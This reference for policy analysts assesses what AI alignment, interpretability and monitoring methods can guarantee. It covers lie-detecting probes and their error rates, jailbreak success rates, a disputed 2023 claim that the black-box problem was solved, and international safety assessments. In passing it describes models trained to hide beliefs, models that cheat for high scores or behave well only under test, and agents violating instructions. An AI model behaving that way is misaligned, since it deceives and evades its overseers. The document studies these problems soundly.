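# What AI alignment and interpretability methods can and cannot guarantee: a reference for policy analysts

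## What does it mean for an AI safety method to be mature?

AI safety methods are the techniques that developers, researchers and governments use to make AI models behave as people intend, explain what the models do, and detect when they go wrong. Laws, treaties and policy papers rely on these techniques, often without naming them. For example, a rule requiring a company to show that its chatbot does not deceive users needs a working test for deception. Whether the rule works depends on how mature that test is. A test is mature to the extent that people who did not invent it can rely on it for a stated purpose and know how often it will fail.

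### What sits inside a model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. Suppose a bank runs a program of three lines: refuse the loan if the applicant is under 18; refuse it if the applicant missed a payment in the past year; otherwise approve it. Anyone who reads those lines knows what the program will decide for every future applicant and can explain any refusal.

Rather than writing a language model by hand, developers set up a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units in layers, and let it learn from examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes the process. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and other data and give it a task that can be as simple as predicting the next word. When it gets a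 word wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units to reduce the error. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adapt the model to a purpose by showing it good answers to imitate, or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify, as in mathematics.

The connection strengths are the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model turns input into output. A leading model has billions or trillions of them. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input, so they can change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. For example, suppose a unit has two weights, 0.8 and −0.5. When it receives the numbers 2 and 3, it multiplies each by its weight and adds the results: 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 =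 0.1. Units of a common type pass on a positive result and replace a negative one with zero, so this unit passes on 0.1. If it receives 1 and 4 instead, the sum is −1.2 and it passes on 0.

Someone with the complete file of weights can follow every one of these multiplications for any input and reproduce the model's output exactly, but will still not know why the model refused the loan. No number in the file stands for "missed a payment" the way a line of the bank's program does. Bengio and colleagues explain that models represent information across many units at once, which makes it hard to isolate the parts responsible for any one behaviour. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

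An AI system is called a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its internal workings. Open-weight models are black boxes too. Anyone can download and modify their weights, but people can only partly translate those numbers into reasons for what the model does. In 2023 the UK Parliament heard that this problem had a solution, but three years later Bengio and colleagues still call the techniques for explaining outputs unreliable.

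### Shaping, explaining, watching

Alignment means both the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend and the research that aims to make it do so. Alignment training changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights. Its main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answer that earn high ratings. But people can give high ratings to bad answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who shows a chatbot a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and receives only praise. Christiano helped invent the technique, and he and Wiblin (2026) describe a worse problem in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. On their account, training now produces models that cheat for high scores and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly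 when developers penalise the cheating.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations, so it requires access to them. It does not change the model on its own. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to detect one property, such as whether an answer is false.

Oversight covers the ways people, or AI systems acting for them, observe and correct what a model does. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a second AI system that reads the first one's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer), and a clerk who must approve each payment before an AI agent makes it. None of these requires knowing how the model reached its decision. But the clerk may be too slow, or may trust the agent too readily, a habit researchers call automation bias.

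Success at one of these jobs does not carry over to the others. Alignment training can improve a model that nobody can explain, and an accurate explanation of a fault does not fix it. The same tool can also serve different jobs. A probe belongs to interpretability while a researcher studies it in a laboratory, but a company that runs it on live conversations and blocks the answers it flags is using it for oversight. If the company then trains the model not to trigger the probe, it is using the probe for alignment training. This may spoil the probe as a monitor, since Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring can become unreliable when developers optimise a system against the monitor's scores.

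### Evidence that a method helps, and a guarantee

People who call a method effective may mean that the model usually behaved better with it than without it in the cases they tried. They may also mean that the method guarantees the model will never do a certain thing under stated conditions. We can make this stronger claim about the bank's program, because an auditor can confirm by reading its code, without testing any applicants, that nobody under 18 gets a loan.

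A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could list, so testers can only sample them. If a model trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions refuses ten thousand of them in English, that is good evidence that the training worked, but the model may still answer a request in Swahili or Morse code. Researchers have obtained forbidden answers from models in both ways. Many current models resist these particular tricks, but new ones keep appearing, and Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet a numerical threshold of reliability, and conclude that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Mathematical proofs could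 provide such assurances in principle, but in practice they assume that conditions in use match conditions in the test, and nobody can yet scale them to large models. Statistical bounds, which would limit the probability of a failure without ruling it out, are a more modest aim.

How strong a claim a method must support depends on its use. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and a moderate signal is enough, even if the tool responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. Under the strong hope, a detector supports a high-confidence statement about the model, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has some forbidden goal. Such a statement could help support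 a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given use. Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope "well out of reach for current methods" and the weak one plausible. If they are right, current detectors could be useful in an inspection regime that includes other checks, but they cannot justify a licence that depends on the detector alone.

### Four questions

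Most safety methods fall somewhere between a promising experiment and a guarantee. This reference uses four questions of its own to help judge where a method falls. No regulator or scientific body has issued them as a standard.

1. On which models did researchers test the method?
2. Did they know the right answer independently of the method?
3. How often does the method miss, and how often does it raise a false alarm?
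4. Has anyone outside the team that developed it repeated the result?

A method's maturity depends partly on which models it has been tested on. Researchers often work on small or old models, while companies have more capable models in-house than any they sell. The test setting also matters because some models now distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness), and these models may behave well only during tests.

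Often nobody has the right answer at hand. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks whether a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls should take the blood thinner warfarin. Even an experienced doctor needs time to judge the reply. A rater without that time or training will reward the answer that sounds right, and a study that uses such ratings to score the model will count that as success.

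A method's rate of missed problems and its rate of false alarms are useful only together, because an alarm that rings constantly misses nothing. Having outsiders repeat a test guards against both honest mistakes and self-interest. This is rare for the largest models, because building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and its developer usually keeps the details private.

### A lie detector that catches 95% of lies

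Suppose a company announces a lie detector that catches 95% of planted lies in a small language model. Planted lies are lies that researchers deliberately induce through instructions or training.

A detector of this kind is usually a probe. To build one, researchers have the model complete factual statements after telling it either to be honest or to deceive, and record its activations. They then fit a multiplier to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the deceptive cases and low for the honest ones. For a new answer, the probe averages this score over the words and flags the answer if the average passes a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of ordinary harmless answers.

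The company tested a small model, which is less of a weakness than it sounds. Cooney and colleagues ran four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, the largest with about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all four did better on the more capable models. But these models lied because a prompt told them to. Policymakers worry more about a model that learned to lie in training, so Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine forms, but when asked directly whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. On these 13 models, three of the four detectors did far worse, and only an AI judge that reads the chain of thought remained strong. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies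 a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5. A standard probe dropped from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, and a new probe, which reads the activations after a follow-up question ("did you lie?"), dropped from 0.81 to 0.65. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which adds examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the usual training data, finds that the choice of lies to train on also substantially changes what a probe can detect.

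Next, how does the company know that its planted lies are lies? *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule. A reply counts as a lie if the instruction was to deceive and the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This is sensible, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it may not be enough. A model under orders to deceive may only be playing a part. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be running off a reflex, with no more strategy in it than a stick insect's camouflage. And a prompt can alter what the model treats as true, in which case its false answer is, in a sense, sincere. (Talk of a model's "beliefs" is shorthand here for information that guides its answers across many situations.)

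Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of models that researchers had trained to deceive. For their own 13, they looked for the belief in the chain of thought, then checked whether it carried over to new tasks, as with the French translation. They acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. The test can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, which is partly why the AI judge, their best detector, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This matters less for the weak hope, which may require only that a detector help catch bad behaviour, whatever the model believes.

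The 95% figure means that the detector misses one lie in twenty, but it doesn't include the false-alarm rate. Suppose that rate is 1%, and the company runs the detector on a million answers, of which a thousand are lies. The detector would flag 950 lies and 9,990 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in eleven would point to a lie. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports on transcripts of Google's Gemini using software tools. The probe scored 0.979 on a common summary measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. It caught 56.8% of the cases with the threshold set for 2% false alarms, and 18.9% with the threshold set for 1%.

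*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results at the same strict setting. At 1% false alarms, the best probe for each model flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour began than either a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large recent open-weight model, or the model's own reports about itself. This supports using probes alongside other monitors. It only compares monitors, though, and a regulator would still need to know how many lies the better one misses.

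The last question is whether anyone else has tried the company's detector. That example is invented, but a real case closely resembles it. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The paper described a threshold that 1% of whole answers would pass, but the code set the threshold using the individual word fragments of all the answers pooled together. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

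Retesting can also show that a score measures something other than what it seemed to. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on models answering in character, for example as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones within the same role. Several had learned to track something that only correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following instructions or how likely its wording was. The company's 95% could likewise reflect whether the model was following instructions, and further tests on the same kind of planted lie would not reveal this. Cooney and colleagues have released their datasets, trained models and detectors, so other groups can now retest the 73.2% and their other figures in the same way.

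## Was the black-box problem solved in 2023, as Parliament was told?

The black-box problem was not solved in 2023. At the end of that year, nobody could explain how a large language model arrived at its answers, although researchers could explain fragments of behaviour in small models. But Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told both the US president and a House of Lords committee that the problem had been solved. The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, and replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements, list the models they worked on or give an error rate, so officials had no specific method to check.

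### Who received the claim, and when

President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI on 30 October 2023. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, links the order to the aim of gaining the benefits of open models while managing their risks. By 3 November, a group of investors, engineers and researchers had sent Biden a letter objecting to the order's likely effect on open-source AI. McNamara (2023), who says he signed the letter, summarised it that day in *Open Source AI*.

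The letter's best-known signatories were the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. About a dozen others signed it, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would end in catastrophe, quote the letter to attack it. Their quotation is still credible, because a partner at the firm put nearly the same sentence on the official record a month later.

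That partner was Martin Casado. On 6 December 2023 he took part in the eighth of a series of AI forums for US senators. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists his statement alongside one by Yoshua Bengio, who now leads the *International AI Safety Report*. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado told the senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

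The Lords evidence is harder to date. Yudkowsky and Soares place it after the Biden letter. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) cites it as LLM0114 but gives no date. The committee must have had it by 29 January 2024, when it ordered the report to be printed. Casado's statement could have come before or after the evidence.

The firm reused long passages. Casado warned senators of the military and intelligence risks "if we let our AI momentum wane". *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* applies the same warning to "the UK and aligned western governments". The passage still begins by calling America's AI leadership crucial, which suggests that the firm adapted an American draft for British readers.

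### Why the firm needed the black box to be open

Casado used the claim to argue against regulating open-source AI. He said that prohibiting or inhibiting open-source AI would let large companies shape the rules in their favor, leave academics without models they could afford to study, and make AI less safe. He made the black-box claim as part of the safety argument.

Casado based his safety argument on ordinary software. When programmers publish their code, thousands or even millions of people can check each line for flaws, and they find and fix problems that might go unnoticed for years in a company's private product. He concluded that this scrutiny makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

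The argument works for something like the bank's loan program, but an open-weight model's behavior depends on its weights, which volunteers cannot check line by line. This black-box objection removes most of the reason to expect public scrutiny to find flaws. Casado needed to answer it, and he wrote that the recent advances ensured "the integrity of open source code models".

He could have made a more modest case that doesn't depend on the black-box problem having been solved. People who have a model's weights can test it, attack it, retrain it and study its activations, while outsiders can do much less with a model they can reach only through a company's website. Cooney and colleagues' comparison of lie detectors, for example, relied on open-weight models. Two advocates of openness made roughly this case to the Lords. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that open models let more people experiment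 with the technology, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, said that openness improved transparency and let a community make improvements.

The modest case leaves a difficulty that Google DeepMind raised with the committee. Once a model is openly available, people can get around its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. When volunteers find a flaw in a web browser, its users have good reason to install the fix, but someone who wants a model to write malware will keep the unfixed version. Open scrutiny may therefore reveal a dangerous capability without removing it, even if interpretability improves a great deal.

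The firm also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it backs startups that compete with the largest AI companies. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) quotes the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz calling parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software. Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules in their own favour. That concern has merit whether or not anyone understands how a model works internally.

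### What researchers could do in late 2023

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as an example of what a solution would look like. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what every number in the program meant and predict with some confidence how changing one would affect its play.

Interpretability researchers had nothing like this for language models. One of the field's most encouraging results came out in October 2023, a few weeks before the Biden letter. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), of the AI company Anthropic, studied a very small language model. It had one layer, where large models have dozens, and the part they examined had 512 units. Each unit responded to a mix of unrelated things, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features,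 each meant to stand for one concept. They found more than 4,000 features, many of which stood for things people could recognise, such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

This was real progress, but the model was far too small to hold a useful conversation. Knowing that a feature responds to legal language is not enough to predict what a model will do with a contract. Nobody had done the same for the kind of model the public was using, let alone shown that the features accounted for all of its behaviour.

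Even a year later, the demonstration that most impressed Yudkowsky was about a single wrong answer. Chatbots tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, collected statistics on which texts most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller models, and had another AI system summarise them in English. They then asked the model which number was bigger. Some of the most strongly activated positions had also been activated by texts about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

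Yudkowsky applauded, and then noted that anyone could have fixed the same fault trivially in a five-line program. He and Soares guess that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. They say themselves that they did not calculate this figure, so it should not be used as a measurement. The demonstration is better evidence, because it shows what skilled people could do with a small model at the end of 2024, about a year after the firm had declared the problem solved. (Later tools reach much larger models, and what they still miss is a subject of its own.)

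### The replies, and two admissions

Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind interpretability team that works on reverse-engineering models, replied that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". He did not think the statement could be a reasonable misreading of the research. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people do not understand how neural networks work.

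Interpretability researchers might have a reason to call their own problem unsolved, but Casado and Carmack had signed the claim that it was solved. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement was not true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

Carmack's second remark may explain why so many capable people signed a letter containing the sentence. They were signing to defend open-source software, and the black box was a side issue to them. McNamara's summary from that week covers innovation, security, transparency and the history of open source. It does not mention a solution to the black-box problem, which would have been the most newsworthy thing in the letter. A long list of expert signatures is good evidence that the experts support a letter's conclusion,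 but much weaker evidence that they checked each technical claim in it.

### What other witnesses told the Lords

The committee opened its inquiry into large language models in July 2023 and published its report on 2 February 2024. It questioned 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, was its adviser.

On 8 November 2023, days after the Biden letter, John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, spoke to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He told it that industries such as civil aviation design software so that engineers can quickly find and fix a sudden fault. In a footnote, the committee gave the example of a computer failure that disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, when engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not believe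 this kind of safety analysis was possible yet for language models, and thought it should be a research priority.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that operators of nuclear plants have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models could not do so. OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to sound confident, wrote that scientific measurement of the risks from the most advanced systems was "still nascent".

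The written evidence supported the same conclusion. The committee drew on submissions from the Royal Statistical Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Oxford Internet Institute, Microsoft, Google and the security company NCC Group to list continuing problems with language models, including the difficulty of interpreting their "black-box processes". Google and Microsoft had an interest too, because they wanted more guardrails on powerful open models, but the statisticians and engineers had no obvious stake in the dispute over those models.

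### What the committee did with the claim

The committee contradicted the claim without mentioning it. It wrote that people call the process a black box because "it is not always possible to trace exactly" how an input leads to an output, and added that efforts to improve this were under way. If anything, that wording is generous, since it could leave a reader thinking that researchers can usually trace the path. Elsewhere the committee more bluntly called language models "very complex and poorly understood", and warned that if a model linked to water, gas or electricity systems suddenly failed, its black-box nature could make the failure extremely difficult to fix.

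The committee's formal conclusions also treated interpretability as an unsolved problem, contrary to the firm's claim. The committee considered whether the government should acquire its own language model, and found that one could be of substantial value "if challenges around reliability, ethics, security and interpretability can be resolved". It thought it too early to use such models in critical infrastructure or the legal system.

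Andreessen Horowitz still had some influence on the report. The committee cited its evidence on the danger of ceding commercial advantage to hostile states, the risks of a market dominated by closed models, and the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from nearer problems. It quoted the firm's warning against a "government-protected cartel" and concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It also judged that banning open models entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, though it wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to review whether some kinds of model are safe to publish. The committee agreed with the firm on much of what it cared about while still regarding models as black boxes, which is good evidence that the case for open models did not depend on the false claim that the black-box problem had been solved.

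Analysts should not cite the firm's statement in the inquiry's evidence as something Parliament accepted, because committees publish what witnesses send them without necessarily checking it.

### Whether anyone corrected the record

Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither Andreessen Horowitz nor any of the signatories has contacted the British or American government to correct the claim. The UK Parliament's *Large language models*, a dated list of the inquiry's publications, includes the report, the government's response of May 2024 and letters between the committee's chair, ministers and regulators, but nothing from Andreessen Horowitz. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's account but does not prove it, because the list leaves out written evidence and so would not show a replacement submission.

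The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), the official record, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who had chaired the committee, moved that the House "takes note" of the report. Peers use such motions to discuss a report without deciding anything, so agreeing to this one could not endorse or withdraw the firm's evidence.

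## What do official scientific assessments say these methods can do?

When the Lords committee considered the claim that the black-box problem had been solved, it had no international scientific assessment to check the claim against. There are now three: the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a preliminary report from a United Nations panel. Broadly, they describe today's methods as helpful but unable to guarantee how a leading model will behave. How far a policy paper can rely on that finding depends on who wrote each assessment, when, and from what evidence.

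### Who writes them, and who has the last word

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit backed a shared scientific report, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the work. Countries nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. The Chair appoints the writers and has the final say on content and wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix, but they cannot block it. The writers may use work that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves fast. They must not recommend policies.

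The UK government wrote the organisational part of these rules for the first report, published in January 2025. Its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice still referred to them in July 2025, when officials updated the list of panel members.

The second edition, published in February 2026, had a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The listed countries include China but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Bengio and colleagues also took comments from civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nominees can have a modest role. Ireland's nominee to the first edition described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025).

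A sentence in the Safety Report is therefore the judgement of Bengio and his writers after wide review. No government has signed it, so it would be inaccurate to write that "thirty governments agree" that a safeguard works. Because the report is barred from giving policy advice, Bengio and colleagues can write that a method often fails, but readers must decide for themselves whether a legislator should drop a rule that depends on it.

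The 2026 edition covers evidence that appeared before December 2025. The same team issues shorter updates between editions because the field moves too quickly for one publication a year (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The Second Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, released in November 2025, focuses on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

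*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes that Singapore organised in May 2026. Casper, Mindermann and a third lead writer worked with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They call it a consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". Because it covers what researchers should do next, readers often have to infer how mature a method is. For example, if experts list reliable unlearning as urgent research, they do not think they have it yet.

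The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* in 2026. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, may not consider military uses, and aim to inform policy without prescribing it. According to the report's page, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

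The UK's AI Security Institute helps run the Safety Report's secretariat and also publishes its own research, such as Cooney and colleagues' comparison of lie detectors. A study like this reports one team's findings, with error rates, and isn't meant to represent the view of the field.

### The verdicts, method by method

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition has the fullest set of verdicts, with a sentence or two on what each safeguard offers and where it falls short. The table below condenses seven of these verdicts and adds points from the other assessments. It separates interpretability from mathematical verification, which Bengio and colleagues put in a single row, because reading a model's activations and proving a theorem about its behaviour involve different difficulties.

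| Method | What it offers (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) | Where it falls short (same source) | What other assessments add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training with human feedback | Effectively teaches models beneficial behaviour | Pushing too hard for human approval can make models flatter or deceive people | People's ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) |
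| Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist | Effectively makes models resist attempts at misuse | Attackers keep finding new ways through | Skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten tries (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) |
| Machine unlearning | Targets specific harmful capabilities for removal | The removal may not hold, and other capabilities may suffer | Retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it (Bengio and colleagues, 2025); making it reliable in open-weight models is a research priority (Casper and Mindermann) |
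| Interpretability tools | Can support more confident claims that a model is safe | They rely on assumptions and rarely perform as well as other methods in practice | They matter more and more in the search for hidden dangerous behaviour (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) |
| Monitors of internal computation | Can detect deception efficiently | Current versions lack robustness and reliability | Outsiders can check them on closed models only if developers grant deeper access (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) |
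| Chain-of-thought monitors | Effectively help people spot flaws in a model's reasoning | They can be unreliable, and training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead | Promising, provided the written reasoning is faithful and people can read it (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) |
| Formal verification, or mathematical proof | Could prove that a model meets a stated safety condition | Proofs assume that real use matches the test, and nobody can yet scale them to large models | No scientific guarantee exists that AI agents will follow instructions (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) |

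A method's place in the table does not indicate how widely developers use it. Bengio and colleagues write that developers use adversarial training on almost all leading models, although attackers keep getting past it, but have rarely used interpretability or formal verification in products.

Two safeguards outside these seven receive better assessments. Content filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, are the only safeguard that Bengio and colleagues call "very effective" in their 2026 table, though some attacks get past them. Citing one study, they also report that removing harmful examples from the training data protects an open-weight model from tampering ten times more effectively than defences added later. Casper and Mindermann agree, calling careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

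### What "useful but imperfect" commits anyone to

Bengio and colleagues describe their technical safeguards as "useful but imperfect", which means only that the safeguards help in some cases and fail in others. If two filters each received 100,000 requests for malicious code, and one let through 40,000 while the other let through 10, both would fit that description, but a regulator would want to treat them very differently.

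The phrase also leaves out which models researchers tested, how hard anyone tried to break the safeguard, and how many legitimate requests it blocked. The 2026 table gives no error rates and attaches no numbers to words such as "effective". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does define some of its terms numerically, using "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the panel inspired the report, but an analyst cannot read the Safety Report's adjectives as probabilities.

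Bengio and colleagues also call monitors of internal computation an "efficient" way to detect deception, a word that is easy to misread. An efficient method uses few resources for what it delivers. A probe takes very little computation to run because the model has already computed the activations, but it can still miss most lies. The standard probe that Cooney and colleagues tried on models trained to hide something did barely better than guessing.

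Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which interpretability tools helped evaluators identify harmful behaviours. But they also write that these tools are not known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has no good evidence yet that spending it on interpretability would find more than spending it on ordinary testing.

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The November 2025 update says that attackers succeed about half the time if they have ten tries. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, this implies a 6.7% chance of success per try, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. A company could then truthfully announce that the same model resists 93% of attacks, although someone who tried 100 times would get through with a probability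 of about 99.9%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably makes the model look more secure than it is.

The assessments also use terms differently. The UN panel counts chain of thought as an interpretability method and calls it "promising." Bengio and colleagues treat chain of thought as something to monitor, separately from interpretability. A minister who hears that the UN finds interpretability promising may therefore be hearing about written reasoning, which people can read without looking inside the model.

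A sentence that compares a method with what a use requires is more useful than any of these adjectives. Bengio and colleagues write that today's methods make failures rarer, but that many high-stakes uses would need them to be rarer still. This comparison includes no number, but a hospital or a grid operator can learn from it that the improvement falls short of their needs.

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions

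Bengio and colleagues report progress in two areas of technical safeguards since January 2025. Developers have become better at combining several layers of protection, such as a safety-trained model with filters on either side of it, and attacks on leading models succeed less often, though still at a high rate. They report no similar advance for interpretability, unlearning or mathematical proof. By their account, none of the seven methods in the table went from unreliable to reliable during the year.

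Testing before release has become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This also weakens the conclusions about the other methods, because developers use tests to find out whether alignment training or unlearning has worked.

The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its discussion of unlearning uses help with biological threats and the generation of realistic nude images as examples. Its conclusions about unlearning should not be applied to a company's duty to delete someone's personal data, which raises different problems.

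Warnings about AI agents grew stronger between February and July 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though the relevant abilities were improving. In July, the UN panel wrote that evidence was accumulating of agents violating their instructions, and that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems were lacking. Casper and Mindermann wrote that behaviours that undermine control had become a major practical challenge for safety testing. These statements can all be true, since a system may disobey without being able to escape, but an analyst who read only the February edition would miss the later warnings.

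### How old the evidence is

By October 2026, the newest evidence in the Safety Report was about ten months old. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in ten months. Some of the evidence was already old at publication. For example, the newest model in the 2026 edition's graph of attack success rates dates from August 2025.

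A recently published assessment can also rely on older evidence. The UN panel cites a 2023 paper when it describes a probe for honesty, but it does not describe how such probes can fail on new kinds of lie. Two 2026 studies, one by Cooney and colleagues and one by von Klinski and colleagues, found such failures. The Safety Report also omits both studies because of the cut-off.

Because of this lag, a report may overstate how well a safeguard holds if attackers and models have since improved, or understate how mature a tool is if the tool has since improved. Analysts should quote these reports with the cut-off date attached ("on evidence to December 2025") and look for newer studies on the one or two methods that matter to the policy in question.

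### What consensus and company data leave out

The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that, according to Ressa, the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. This rule keeps out eccentric claims but also delays new results, including correct ones, until enough experts accept them. For the Safety Report, the Chair decides when experts disagree, but the report can still explain too little about the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues write that experts significantly disagree about the promise of interpretability and formal verification. They do not set out the two sides in that passage, although the 2024 rules ask for an account of where and why experts disagree.

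The three assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper helped write the Safety Report, and Mindermann advised its Chair. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the Safety Report and are members of the UN panel, which cites the report's 2026 edition. If all three assessments reach the same conclusion, that is good evidence that a well-connected group of experts holds it, but not three separate confirmations that it is correct.

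Much of the underlying data comes from the companies whose products are being assessed. For example, AI developers reported the success rates behind the half-of-ten-tries figure. The UN panel writes that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Public information is also limited on AI tools that help human raters judge difficult answers. Bengio and colleagues call these tools unreliable for now and say the public does not know how far companies use them to train the most advanced models.

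### Why they are still the best place to start

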